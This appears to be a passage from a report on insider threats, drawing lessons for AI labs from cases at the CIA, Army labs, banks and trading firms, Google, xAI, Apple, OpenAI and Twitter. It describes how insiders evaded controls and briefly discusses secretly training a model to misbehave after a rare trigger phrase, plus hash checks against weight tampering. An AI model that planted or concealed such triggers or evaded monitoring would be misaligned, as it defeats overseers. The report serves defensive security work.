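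The developers shared administrator passwords, so no one could tell from an administrator's log entry who had acted. They could also open old data indefinitely, including material from finished work. The unit had not put most of its sensitive tools in separate compartments, and it had no effective controls on thumb drives and other removable media. The task force blamed a culture that too often put creativity and collaboration ahead of security. Yet it found that the network met every agency requirement at the time.

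Prosecutors identified the thief as Joshua Schulte, one of the developers. By their account, managers moved him to another branch in early 2016 after a feud with a colleague, and he lost his administrator rights over a former project. He was still an administrator of the wider system, so he restored those rights himself. Managers noticed, warned him in writing and took administrator powers away from the developers. But an administrator session he had left open on a server still worked. On April 20 he used it to revert part of the system to an earlier state in which he still had his old privileges, copied the backups, undid the reversion and deleted log files. Schneier's *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools* describes trial evidence that Schulte copied a backup that was already months old.

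Schulte denied the theft. A first jury could not agree on the main charges in 2020, but a second convicted him in 2022. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison, a term that also covered offenses involving child sexual abuse images.

Schulte's case has the clearest surplus access of all these cases. He needed the current code for his own tools, but his work didn't require access to his old project or bulk copies of the backups. The case also shows that revoking a permission can take several steps. An administrator who can change access lists can restore the permission, as in Saltzer and Schroeder's O'Hara example, and a session that is already open may continue under the old rights.

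A folder called Gold, on the same network as the stolen files, contained the finished versions of the tools and was better protected. The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have it. The extra protection may explain this, but Gold also held several terabytes, which made it harder to copy.

### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

In autumn 2001 someone mailed at least five letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and politicians. At least 22 people contracted anthrax and five died. The Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, had mailed the letters and had acted alone. Ivins had killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

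Ivins worked on anthrax vaccines and needed live spores. He was also the custodian of RMR-1029, a flask that investigators identified as the source of the mailed spores. If he was guilty, the excess was in how freely he could use his access. He could work alone in the containment laboratory at night, and entry records show that he spent unusually long evenings there shortly before the mailings. As with copying a file, taking a sample would not have shown up in a count of the stock, because a trace of spores is enough to grow more.

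There were warning signs before the attacks. In 2000 Ivins wrote to a colleague about having paranoid and delusional thoughts, and a counselor later said he had told her about taking poison to a young woman's soccer match. A panel of behavioral experts reported in 2011 that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him from a clearance, and that officials could have obtained the records. But the panel reviewed that history after Ivins had died and the government had named him as the killer, and such a history looks different to a clerk who has no crime to connect it with.

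The scientific case is weaker than early official statements suggested. FBI scientists found several genetic variants in the letter spores and matched them to RMR-1029. A National Academies committee agreed in 2011 that the results were consistent with that source, but said the science alone could not prove it. The Government Accountability Office criticized the FBI's statistical methods in 2014. More than 100 other people could have obtained material from the flask, and investigators ruled them out by ordinary detective work. They had earlier pursued the wrong scientist, Steven Hatfill, who later received a government settlement worth $5.8 million. Ivins remains the most likely culprit, and the lessons people draw from his case depend on his guilt.

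### Bunn and Sagan's lessons

Bunn and Sagan wrote their guide for managers of nuclear facilities, but they also drew on cases from banks, armies, casinos and intelligence agencies. The guide warns against ten mistaken assumptions or habits. The cases above support some of these warnings much better than others.

1. *Serious insider problems happen only in other organizations.* The Energy Department's laboratories fit this warning well. Groves fits it badly: he expected spies and had agents watch Oppenheimer himself, but he still missed Fuchs and Hall.
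2. *Background checks will solve the problem.* Fuchs, Hall, Lee, Schulte and Ivins had all received clearance for secret work. Hall was a teenager with little past to investigate. This proves that checks miss people, but not that they stop nobody.
3. *Someone will read the red flags properly.* Ivins and Schulte support the warning. In Lee's case, investigators noticed flags on and off for seventeen years but didn't examine the computer that would have shown what he was doing.
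4. *Insiders will not conspire.* None of these cases involved a proven conspiracy inside the organization. Bunn and Sagan's best evidence is a 2004 robbery at the Northern Bank in Belfast, where opening the vault took two managers. The robbers held both men's families hostage. Prosecutors later accused one manager of taking part, but he was acquitted. Two-party authorization can therefore fail without either party being disloyal.
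5. *One good protection is enough.* Lee had to get past little more than his own declaration that a file was unclassified. Bunn and Sagan also cite a study of 120 types of tamper-evident seal, all of which the testers defeated, in about five minutes on average.
6. *Culture and disgruntlement don't matter.* Schulte had a grievance, and the task force blamed his unit's culture. Fuchs and Hall acted from political conviction, which better treatment by their managers would probably not have changed.
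7. *Insiders don't know how to get around security.* The evidence for this warning is strong. Schulte had helped to run the system he robbed. Robert Hanssen, an FBI official who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's own database for his name to see whether anyone suspected him.
8. *People follow the security rules.* Los Alamos has a long record of broken rules, going back to the physicist Richard Feynman, who cracked safes there during the war as a prank. But the CIA network complied with its rules, and the rules were inadequate.
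9. *Only malicious insiders matter.* Lee is an example if his explanation is true. Ivins is a strained one, because Bunn and Sagan argue that he had no real intent to kill, yet he would have had to put lethal spores in the mail. John Deutch, a CIA director who handled secrets on a computer connected to the internet, illustrates the point with less argument.
10. *Prevention is all that counts.* The CIA unit had not prepared for the exposure of its tools, which supports the warning. In the Los Alamos cases, no preparation could have made Soviet physicists forget what they had learned.

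None of the ten is about giving people less access. Reducing access would have helped most against Schulte, and limiting who could reclassify files would have helped against Lee. Reducing access would have done little against Fuchs, Hall or Ivins, because their jobs required the secrets or spores they are believed to have misused. A second person in the laboratory might have stopped Ivins. Fuchs and Hall carried much of what they gave away in their heads, so the remaining options were to vet them better or watch more closely whom they met.

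### Selection bias

These people appear in the record because someone discovered them, and none of the discoveries began with an access control or a routine check of logs. Soviet telegrams exposed Fuchs and Hall, and the FBI came across Lee's downloads while pursuing another theory. The other two crimes became public through WikiLeaks and the anthrax letters. The CIA's own task force concluded that if the thief had quietly given the tools to another state, the agency might still not have known.

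Discovered cases can give a misleading picture of insider theft, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose ten insiders steal files to publish them and ten steal files for a foreign government, but investigators learn of nine from the first group and only one from the second. A security manager who studied those ten known cases would conclude that 90% of thieves steal to publish, when the true share is half, and would not know about the other ten thefts. Training staff to look for angry colleagues with a cause would then do little to catch a contented employee who copies files for a foreign intelligence service.

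The bias also affects evidence about warning signs. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of insider sabotage in which supervisors or coworkers had noticed worrying behavior by 97% of the saboteurs before they acted. The study covered only saboteurs, so it can't show how many harmless employees behaved the same way. If one employee in 10,000 is a saboteur and 5% of the rest also worry their colleagues, a manager who acts on every such report will investigate about 500 innocent people for each saboteur.

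Investigators searched Lee's computer because they already suspected him of espionage. The Rudman panel mentions numerous other incidents in which staff put classified information on unclassified systems. Without an equally thorough search of his colleagues' computers, nobody can say how unusual his conduct was.

Successful controls produce few well-known cases. An employee who decides not to steal after a request is refused may never be noticed, and agencies keep secret many of the thefts they prevent. Even the CIA's findings became public only after lawyers introduced an excerpt as evidence in court, according to Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*. Cases like these can show how a control failed, but they lack the data on ordinary employees and foiled attempts needed to estimate how often controls work.

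## Insider cases in finance

Several of the costliest insiders in finance changed a trading model or entered false records, then kept making changes to hide what they had done, whereas most of the insiders at the weapons laboratories and the CIA copied material without altering it. Selection bias is slightly less of a problem in the finance cases, because someone eventually has to cover a large trading loss in cash, though a fraud that happens to make money can stay hidden for longer.

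### Two Sigma's model parameters

Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, trades largely on forecasts from computer models. Its researchers design the models, and the firm approves each one before using it with clients' money. A model's behavior depends partly on its parameters, which are numbers a researcher can adjust without rewriting the code. Two Sigma kept some models' parameters in a database, and anyone who could write to it could change a model after its approval. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025), staff had warned that many employees had unrestricted access to the database.

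The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled charges against Two Sigma in January 2025. According to the SEC's order, employees had recognized the database weakness by March 2019, but the firm did not address it until August 2023. Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties and voluntarily repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that had lost money. The penalties also covered exit agreements that required departing employees to state that they had not complained to a government agency.

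In September 2025 the SEC sued Jian Wu, a researcher who had joined Two Sigma in 2018, over changes to the firm's models. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that he secretly altered at least fourteen models between November 2021 and August 2023, and that he presented them as sources of new forecasts when his changes made them effectively replicate the forecasts of other Two Sigma models.

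Copying forecasts can be worth money because of how a firm combines them. Forecasts with unrelated errors are valuable, since the errors partly cancel when the firm takes an average. If two forecasts have errors of the same variance, σ², and a correlation of ρ, the error of their average has a variance of:

σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2

If the two forecasts' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), their average has half the variance of either forecast. If the second is a disguised copy of the first (ρ = 1), averaging gains nothing, and a firm that thinks they are independent will trade too heavily on what is really one forecast. Two Sigma's real system is surely more complicated, but this is roughly why a copied forecast could lead the firm to trade in amounts and concentrations it had not intended, as the SEC alleges.

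The SEC puts the harm to certain clients at $165 million or more. Because of the same changes, other Two Sigma portfolios made over $400 million more than they should have. A manager who looked only at the firm's total profits would therefore have had no reason to worry.

Prosecutors brought criminal charges on the same day. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* that Wu also tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform, and made further changes to hide the earlier ones after the firm had caught him. His pay for 2022 was about $23 million, up from what he said was $2.8 million the year before. Wu was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the indictment, so no court had tested their allegations about his motives.

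In a 2023 court filing, Wu blamed the losses on the firm's "abysmally weak controls" and said that researchers commonly changed their models without approval. If that is true, it helps him and hurts Two Sigma. It would also explain why his changes were hard to spot, since other researchers' changes often lacked approval too.

### Where the likeness to model weights ends

Two Sigma's database resembles a store of model weights in that, after one group tests and approves a model, the model runs on whatever numbers are stored there. An insider with write access can change those numbers without touching the code that reviewers read, and everyone else goes on relying on the old approval.

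An AI company should find it easier than a trading firm to detect a change to a model. Trading models need regular adjustment, so a new parameter value isn't suspicious in itself, whereas the weights of a released version shouldn't change. When evaluators finish testing, the company can compute a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that is practically certain to differ if anyone alters the file. It can then configure its servers to load only files with that fingerprint. This works only if the insider can't also replace the recorded fingerprint, and it doesn't detect tampering before the tests, for example in the training data.

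A change to an AI company's model weights is harder to understand than a change to a trading parameter. A trading parameter usually has a known purpose, so a colleague can compare the old and new values and tell roughly what the edit did. A model can have hundreds of billions of weights, and comparing two versions will show that they differ, but not how the new one will behave.

The motives may also differ. According to prosecutors, Wu wanted a bonus, so his models had to look good, and they affected real trades every day. Even so, the changes went on for about 21 months. Someone who trained a language model to misbehave after a rare phrase would want it to look normal until the phrase appeared, and there would be no daily trading results to examine.

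Two Sigma could also repay its clients. An AI company can restore its own copy of the weights, but it can't recall a tampered version that customers have downloaded, or easily undo what the tampered model has already done.

### Barings

At Barings, a British merchant bank more than 230 years old, one manager had authority over both the trades and the records that should have exposed them. The bank collapsed in February 1995. The Board of Banking Supervision published the official inquiry's findings that July in its *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), and the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) summarizes them.

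Nick Leeson was general manager of the bank's futures subsidiary in Singapore. He effectively ran both the front office, where traders work, and the back office, which confirms their trades with the other party, settles payments and keeps the records. He was authorized to exploit small price differences between the exchanges in Singapore and Osaka, which should have carried little risk. For two and a half years he also bet on the direction of Japanese share and bond prices, moved the losses into secret accounts and falsified the details he reported to his superiors.

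By the end of 1994, Nick Leeson's hidden losses at Barings had passed £200 million, while the group was about to report a profit of £102 million. The losses reached £827 million by 27 February 1995, and a quarter of the gross losses came on a single day. After the costs of closing his positions, the total was £927 million, compared with Barings' capital of roughly £350 million.

Head office had several chances to stop Leeson. Internal auditors reviewed the Singapore office in August 1994 and, according to The Independent, said he should immediately stop supervising its accounting. Managers acted on the audit's recommendations too slowly or not at all. The Reserve Bank of Australia notes that the losses at the end of 1994 might not have brought Barings down, so a prompt response to the audit could well have saved it. Managers also kept sending the Singapore office money. Just before the collapse,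 this funding had reached twice the group's capital, and nobody had fully reconciled the payments with clients' requests or the bank's own positions.

The bank gave Leeson two jobs that no one person should have held together. A reviewer checking whether he needed his permissions for his work would have found that he did. Privilege creep doesn't really describe this case, because he hadn't accumulated permissions from old jobs.

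### Société Générale

Jérôme Kerviel joined the French bank Société Générale in 2000 and worked in middle offices, the departments that support traders and check their work, until he became a trader in 2005. *Mission Green* (2008), the final report of the bank's internal inquiry, describes how he used what he had learned in the middle offices.

Kerviel made large, real bets on share prices and then entered fictitious trades in the opposite direction, so that the bank's systems showed almost no net risk. To keep staff from trying to confirm a fictitious trade with the other party, he often entered the counterparty as "pending" or set a start date some weeks ahead, since staff confirmed such trades only a few days before they took effect. Before a check came due, he canceled the trade and entered another. The inquiry identified 947 fictitious trades of this kind, plus 115 matched purchases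 and sales at false prices that hid his realized profits or losses.

Jérôme Kerviel's desk of eight traders at Société Générale had a combined risk limit of €125 million. His own hidden position reached €30 billion in October 2007 and €49 billion in January 2008. Closing it cost the bank €6.4 billion, or €4.9 billion after subtracting the profit he had concealed in 2007.

The final inquiry into the Kerviel case detected no use of anyone's login without that person's knowledge, although many accounts say he used his colleagues' passwords. That claim came from Société Générale's *Explanatory note about the exceptional fraud* (2008), issued a week after the discovery, which alleged that he had misappropriated other employees' access codes. Less than a month later, the bank's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008) withdrew the seven suspected instances because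 investigators had misread the evidence.

Kerviel had little need for other people's logins. His own account could enter and cancel trades, which his job required. It could also record provisions, which are adjustments to the calculated value of a position. Only trading assistants were meant to record them, but Kerviel did so at least nine times to hide profits. Bauer and colleagues attribute this access to an earlier compliance job, whereas according to the bank's inquiry, no technical barrier stopped traders in general from using the function. His earlier work did leave him with knowledge that no administrator could revoke, namely when each check took place and who performed it.

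A copy of the trade data that Kerviel couldn't edit finally exposed him. In early January 2008, eight fictitious trades triggered an alert about the bank's exposure to one counterparty. Kerviel gave an explanation that the employee handling the alert later admitted not understanding, then canceled the trades, and the alert disappeared. But the day before he canceled them, another department had received a file containing the trades to calculate how much capital the bank had to hold. Its results, a week later, were far too high. Staff traced the problem to the eight trades, and when they asked the supposed counterparty, it did not recognize them.

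The bank had already missed many warnings. Société Générale's *10 Points to Better Understand the Jérôme Kerviel Affair* (2016) acknowledges the widely cited count of 75 and blames Kerviel's lies and forgeries for the failure to act on them. He did forge seven emails, but the final inquiry also found that his managers had not examined his positions closely, and that control staff mostly followed their procedures without checking further whether his explanations were true.

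Kerviel's trading assistant belonged to a division independent of the traders and was supposed to perform the first checks on him, but the assistant entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades. The inquiry suspected collusion but left the question to the courts, which convicted only Kerviel. Separation of duties fails even without collusion if the assistant enters whatever the trader asks for.

Mediapart reports that Kerviel always maintained that his superiors knew what he was doing, and that they denied it. France's highest court upheld his conviction in 2014 but set aside an order that he repay the entire loss, because the lower court had not taken the bank's failings into account. Another court later set the damages at €1 million.

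### Morgan Stanley and the copying of data

Finance has also had ordinary cases of data copying. Between 2011 and 2014, Galen Marsh, an employee of Morgan Stanley's brokerage arm, copied data from about 730,000 customer accounts to a personal server. Outsiders probably then hacked the server, and some of the data appeared online with an offer to sell more. In 2016 the brokerage arm paid $1 million to settle SEC charges that it had failed to protect customer data.

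Marsh got the data from two internal web portals whose authorization checks should have limited employees to the customers they had a business reason to see. The SEC found that the portals had lacked effective checks for more than ten years, and that the firm had neither tested the checks nor monitored how employees used the portals. Unlike privilege creep, this excess access came from a fault in the software that enforced permissions, so a manager could have reviewed Marsh's recorded permissions and found nothing wrong. An AI lab with a careful access list for its checkpoints has the same exposure unless somebody regularly logs in as an ordinary user and tries to open things that should be off limits.

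Even a complete log may not show whether copying was theft. *The cautionary tale of the hedge fund quant and the $30m* (Butcher, 2026) covers a dispute between Cubist, the quantitative trading arm of the hedge fund Point72, and its former research lead Xin Jin. Cubist accuses him of using AI coding tools to take its source code for eventual use at a rival, and cites 4,117 queries as evidence. Jin denies this, saying that AI agents wrote many of the queries and that his job required him to understand every model his team used. Team leaders at an AI lab could often truthfully say the same, which makes it hard to prove that someone read a particular file improperly.

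### The banking-sector study

A 2004 study by the US Secret Service and CERT, a cybersecurity center at Carnegie Mellon University, examined 23 incidents involving 26 insiders in the banking and finance sector between 1996 and 2002. The insiders planned 81% of the incidents in advance and used simple, legitimate commands in 87%. In 61% of the cases, the people who detected the insider had no responsibility for security.

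The sample has only 23 incidents, so one case moves a percentage by more than four points, and it includes only insiders who were caught. Most wanted money and few held technical jobs, so AI researchers might be quite different. The finding about ordinary commands is still believable because it also fits Leeson, Kerviel and Marsh. Security software that looks for hacking tools would have found nothing. Planning ahead gives an insider time to learn which checks are weak, but it also gives colleagues time to notice something.

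### Separation of duties and mandatory leave

The Barings inquiry called clear segregation of duties fundamental to any effective control system. Leeson could not have hidden his losses in the same way if the back office had been independent of him. An AI lab can apply the same principle by preventing people who train or modify a model from writing to the storage that the public-facing service loads from, and by having someone else decide what goes there. Two-party authorization for access to weights applies the principle to a single action. Société Générale's experience suggests that the second person needs enough seniority to refuse and enough time to understand what they are approving.

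Mandatory leave interrupts the concealment of fraud. Many frauds need daily attention, and a colleague who covers the desk may receive a query that the absent person would have explained away. The US Federal Reserve told banks in 1996 that employees in sensitive positions should be away for at least two consecutive weeks a year. On four occasions, one of Kerviel's managers formally raised his reluctance to take vacation, but accepted his explanation that his father had died. If managers can waive the leave requirement, an employee who is hiding fraud can avoid it by giving a sympathetic reason.

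In the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2022 survey of fraud cases, the median loss and median duration were both at least 50% lower at organizations with mandatory vacation or job rotation. The survey covers only known frauds, though, and organizations that enforce vacations probably have other good controls too, so the real effect of leave may be much smaller.

Mandatory leave would protect an AI lab less than it protects a bank. It might expose a researcher who has to falsify results every week, but it would not expose someone who copied the weights once or planted a hidden behavior that needs no upkeep. The lab would also have to suspend the person's account and scheduled jobs during the leave, since they could otherwise keep working remotely.

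### Reconciliation and model change control

Independent reconciliation means comparing two records that different people control. It has the best track record in these cases, because such a comparison caught Kerviel. But it works well in banking partly because every trade has another party who can confirm whether it exists. An AI lab has no such party for its weights or test scores, so it has to create a second record itself, for example by sending logs and fingerprints to a system that researchers and their administrators can't edit. A separate team can also rerun a sample of evaluations and compare the scores.

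Model change control is the most directly transferable of these practices. In 2011 guidance, US bank regulators told banks to ensure that only approved parties could alter a model's code and that every change left a record for auditors. Typically, a researcher proposes a change, someone else tests it, and a restricted account installs the exact version that passed. If Two Sigma had enforced such a process on its parameter database, Wu would have needed an accomplice or a technical break-in to make the changes he allegedly made after approval. The process might not have stopped him from using misleading test data before approval, so the reviewer has to choose the data as well.

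The process would be far too slow for everyday research, where people alter experimental models many times a day. A lab can exempt those models and apply change control only when a model moves into serious evaluation, wide internal use or release. Researchers then keep most of their freedom, but someone has to enforce the boundary, because a useful experimental model can easily end up in daily use without approval.

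There is less evidence that banks can make such controls work reliably than their long use suggests. The accounting firm PwC (2008) checked Société Générale's first ten corrective measures about three months after the fraud came to light and thought most of them were well designed. But the bank had fully introduced regular password changes on only a quarter of the applications it had targeted, and technical problems had blocked a check on the cash that traders' positions required. Some new alerts also flagged routine trades, which added work for the staff who investigated them.

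Société Générale had published Kerviel's methods in detail, so other banks could have learned from them. Yet in 2011, the Swiss bank UBS lost $2.3 billion on trades by Kweku Adoboli, a trader in London who had previously worked in its back office. Like Kerviel, he hid his bets with fictitious trades that had delayed settlement dates.

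## Insider cases at technology companies and AI labs

Insiders who steal from technology companies are often about to change jobs. CERT, the Carnegie Mellon center behind the banking study, also studied insiders who stole source code, designs, business plans and similar material, and found that more than half took at least some of it within 30 days of leaving. If thefts were spread evenly over a three-year job, any given 30 days would contain less than 3% of them. The difference is large, though the comparison is rough because someone who copied files all year and again in the final week also counts as stealing near departure.

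Engineers who leave for competitors may make up so many of the known cases partly because employers look more closely at them. A company has good reason to search the old laptop of an engineer who has joined a competitor and much less reason to search the laptop of one who stays, so thefts by people who stay are probably undercounted.

CERT's researchers described two patterns. An "entitled independent" acts mostly alone and takes work they helped to create, often because they feel it belongs to them. An "ambitious leader" wants a whole product or research program and recruits colleagues to get the parts they can't reach. Least privilege does little to stop an entitled independent, who needs access to their own work. It is more useful against an ambitious leader, because narrower permissions force the leader to persuade more colleagues, any of whom might report the plan.

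### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and wrote software for the data centers where it trains and runs AI models. Prosecutors said that from May 2022 he spent about a year copying confidential material to a personal cloud account. The material covered the design of Google's AI chips, the software that lets thousands of them work together, and the network cards that connect them. After the trial, the Justice Department said it totaled more than two thousand pages.

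According to the indictment, Ding pasted the contents of Google's files into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Software that scans for confidential files leaving a network may identify them by their label or origin, which a PDF made this way does not keep. His job also authorized him to read confidential material about the hardware and software, so opening the originals would have looked normal.

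A Chinese startup offered Ding the job of chief technology officer in June 2022, and by May 2023 he had founded his own AI company in Shanghai. In December 2023, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China, which made it look as though he had come to work.

Google first caught a smaller theft when it detected files that Ding had uploaded from China on December 2, 2023. He told an investigator that he wanted the files as a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted them. He resigned on December 26. Three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of the Shanghai company. Google searched his older network activity only after learning this, and found the year of uploads.

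A review of the 30 days before Ding's resignation would have caught the December upload but missed everything from the first year. CERT's finding therefore supports checking recent activity first, but not limiting the review to it.

In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison and each theft count up to ten. His lawyer had argued that thousands of Google employees could open the documents, so they could hardly be trade secrets. The jury rejected that defense, but letting thousands of people read a document does make it easier to steal and harder to protect in court.

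### xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

Xuechen Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first engineers and helped develop and train Grok. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) describes the complaint xAI filed against him in August 2025. According to xAI, Li finished selling about $7 million of its stock on July 25 and copied trade secrets onto his own devices the same day. He resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI that was due to start on August 19.

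xAI says it discovered the copying on August 11, in a routine review of security logs. That was 17 days after the copying and two weeks after he resigned, so he had time to pass the files on, though the complaint did not allege that he ever worked at OpenAI. The company also says that Li confessed in a handwritten note, with his criminal lawyer present, and later handed over his devices. But he had changed the password to an important account on the day xAI found the copying, which kept investigators out of it.

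Neither Li nor OpenAI immediately responded to Bloomberg's questions. In September 2025 a federal judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. xAI then sued OpenAI separately, accusing it of poaching employees to get trade secrets, which OpenAI denied. The judge dismissed the first version of that suit in February 2026 because xAI had not adequately alleged that OpenAI encouraged the thefts or used what was taken. She allowed xAI to amend the suit.

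If the complaint is accurate, Li copied the files three days before he resigned, so ending his access when he resigned would not have stopped him. Monitoring that flags departing employees has the same timing problem, because they know they are leaving before the company does. Narrower permissions might have reduced what he could take, but someone who trains a model needs to know a great deal about how it works. Preventing him from copying files to personal devices would probably have helped more.

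### Apple's suit over a former engineer

Chang Liu, an iPhone engineer, left Apple for OpenAI's hardware division. Apple sued in July 2026, alleging that he could still open its internal file servers after starting his new job. Gurman (2026), in *OpenAI engineer’s ‘LOL’ moment set stage for legal fight with Apple*, reports that Liu had never returned a company MacBook and had found a software bug that let him in. "LOL, I found out I can access the [network storage], so funny," he allegedly wrote to Alyssa Peng, a former colleague still at Apple. Apple alleges that he then downloaded presentations, hardware designs, manufacturing details and testing procedures.

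Liu needed no Apple permissions after he left, so all of his alleged access was surplus. The bug resembles the fault in Morgan Stanley's web portals, in that an access review might have correctly listed him as a former employee while the servers still accepted his requests. A company can test for this kind of fault by trying to log in with a recently closed account and an unreturned laptop.

Apple also alleges that Peng used her own laptop to help Liu obtain information, months before she joined OpenAI herself. Neither fixing the bug nor any offboarding procedure for Liu would have prevented this, because Peng was still an authorized user.

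Apple's allegations extend well beyond one engineer. It alleges that OpenAI's hardware chief, Tang Tan, asked candidates to bring unreleased components to job interviews, and that OpenAI gave new recruits a checklist for avoiding Apple's security staff. OpenAI replied that it has "no interest in other companies' trade secrets" and later published emails and private messages to contradict parts of Apple's story. According to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Releases Records Disputing Apple’s Trade-Secret Account*, these records support only some of OpenAI's rebuttal. Apple has asked for an injunction, but when that article appeared, the court had made no findings on whether anyone took or used trade secrets.

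OpenAI has made a similar accusation in return. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Employee Sent Over 100 Confidential Files* (2026) describes an October filing about someone who came to OpenAI from Apple, stayed six months and returned to Apple. OpenAI says he sent more than a hundred files about an unreleased device to personal accounts, some of them just after midnight on his last day, in June. Apple answered that it had been unable to find any confidential OpenAI information. OpenAI says it learned of the transfers only through a forensic investigation that Apple's lawsuit had prompted.

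Cutting off a departing executive's access early protects secrets but leaves their successor unable to ask them about the work. When Tan announced in late 2023 that he was leaving, Apple let him stay until February to manage the handover. According to Gurman, he had already begun working on the venture that OpenAI later bought. When Paul Meade, who ran Apple's smart glasses work, left for OpenAI in June 2026, Apple showed him out quickly without a transition period.

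### Contractors with an account still open

An insider can destroy data much faster than a departing engineer can collect it. Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twin brothers from Virginia, worked for Opexus, a contractor that hosts records for US government agencies. Opexus dismissed both in an online meeting on the afternoon of February 18, 2025. The indictment alleges that Sohaib tried to log in about five minutes later and failed because the company had closed his account, but Muneeb's account still worked.

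Over the next hour or so, according to the indictment, Muneeb deleted about 96 databases of government information, many holding records about freedom of information requests. He also blocked other users from changing databases before he deleted them. About a minute after deleting a Department of Homeland Security database, prosecutors say, he asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs. Prosecutors charged the brothers in December 2025. Muneeb pleaded guilty, and a federal jury then convicted Sohaib in 2026. A decade earlier, both had pleaded guilty to crimes that included breaking into State Department systems, which raises a separate question about how they got such access.

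On the government's timeline, closing an account within ten minutes would have been too slow, though many companies would consider the end of the working day prompt. Opexus apparently closed one brother's account in time, but the other brother's account was enough to delete the data. An employer that plans to dismiss someone who can delete data should remove that access before the meeting starts, and should check every account the person holds or can borrow.

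Closing the account may not end access already in progress. As in the earlier checkpoint request, a service may accept a signed token until it expires without checking whether the account still exists. If a token lasts eight hours and someone signs in at 4:45 p.m., disabling the account at 4:50 could leave them with access until 12:45 a.m. An administrator also has to cancel open sessions and tokens and change any shared passwords. Joshua Schulte's open administrator session at the CIA was this kind of problem.

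Dismissals aren't always planned, and employees can become angry without losing their jobs, so an AI lab shouldn't depend on revoking access at exactly the right time. Two-party authorization for bulk deletion would have forced Muneeb to find an accomplice with working access. Backups under a different administrator's control would have limited the damage if he had found one. These measures are a small burden compared with losing months of training checkpoints, and they rarely interrupt ordinary research because few people need to delete whole databases.

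### Twitter's user records

Twitter's internal tools let employees look up users' private details, including email addresses, phone numbers and the IP addresses they had logged in from. Some staff needed this access to help users or answer legal requests. According to US prosecutors, two employees used their access in 2014 and 2015 to help Saudi Arabia identify its critics.

Ahmad Abouammo managed partnerships with prominent users in the Middle East. He received a luxury watch and at least $300,000 from a Saudi official, and prosecutors said he looked up information about an anonymous account that criticized the royal family. In 2022 a jury convicted him of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, among other charges, and a judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison.

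Ali Alzabarah was an engineer who kept Twitter's systems running. An FBI complaint alleges that he accessed the data of more than 6,000 users between May 21 and November 18, 2015. These included at least 33 accounts about which Saudi police had made emergency requests to Twitter. He flew to Saudi Arabia the day after the company confronted and suspended him, and he has never stood trial. The jury in Abouammo's case heard evidence about Alzabarah's lookups, and Abouammo's lawyers argued that Alzabarah was the real culprit. The New York Times later reported that Western intelligence officials had alerted Twitter.

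Abouammo's job gave him some plausible reasons to open a prominent user's record. Alzabarah, an engineer who maintained servers, had little or no reason to open thousands of records, so least privilege would have been most useful against him. Twitter could have hidden personal details from engineers by default and required a support ticket for each exception. Even a limit of ten records a day, with approval for more, would have slowed him down or made him explain himself.

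Neither measure would have protected every dissident. A support worker with a legitimate ticket can still pass on what a lookup reveals, and a single lookup can be enough to put someone in prison. When people keep such access, someone needs to check afterward why they used it.

Support permissions are also hard to take back once a company depends on them. In 2022 Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, alleged that about half of its employees could reach sensitive live systems and user data. Twitter said his account was misleading. An AI company faces the same problem with the tools its staff use to investigate bugs and abuse. These tools may let staff read customers' chatbot conversations, which can reveal far more than a phone number.

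### The recording device at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had plugged it into a USB port and hidden it in toilet paper. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) accuses Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who had been an engineer at the company since July 2025, of planting the device. The department says he had no authority to enter the room or join its meetings, which often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

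*FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) gives more of the FBI's account. About six weeks before the discovery, Alfozan allegedly asked an AI agent inside OpenAI which rooms held six or more people and where external partners usually met. In late September, someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to get help building an encrypted recorder. The complaint doesn't charge her. Only executives and their assistants could reserve the room, but it had no camera when the device was installed. Cameras elsewhere showed Alfozan nearby on ten days in September, including for four hours on September 28, the day investigators think he installed the device.

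OpenAI said it used its own models to study the device and work out who had planted it. It called the FBI and put a camera in the room. On October 5, according to the complaint, the camera recorded Alfozan checking behind the television. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) captions an image from that day as showing him planting the device, but staff had found it five days earlier. Also on October 5, security staff searched a bag he had left in a printer room and found a second recording board. The FBI arrested him on October 9.

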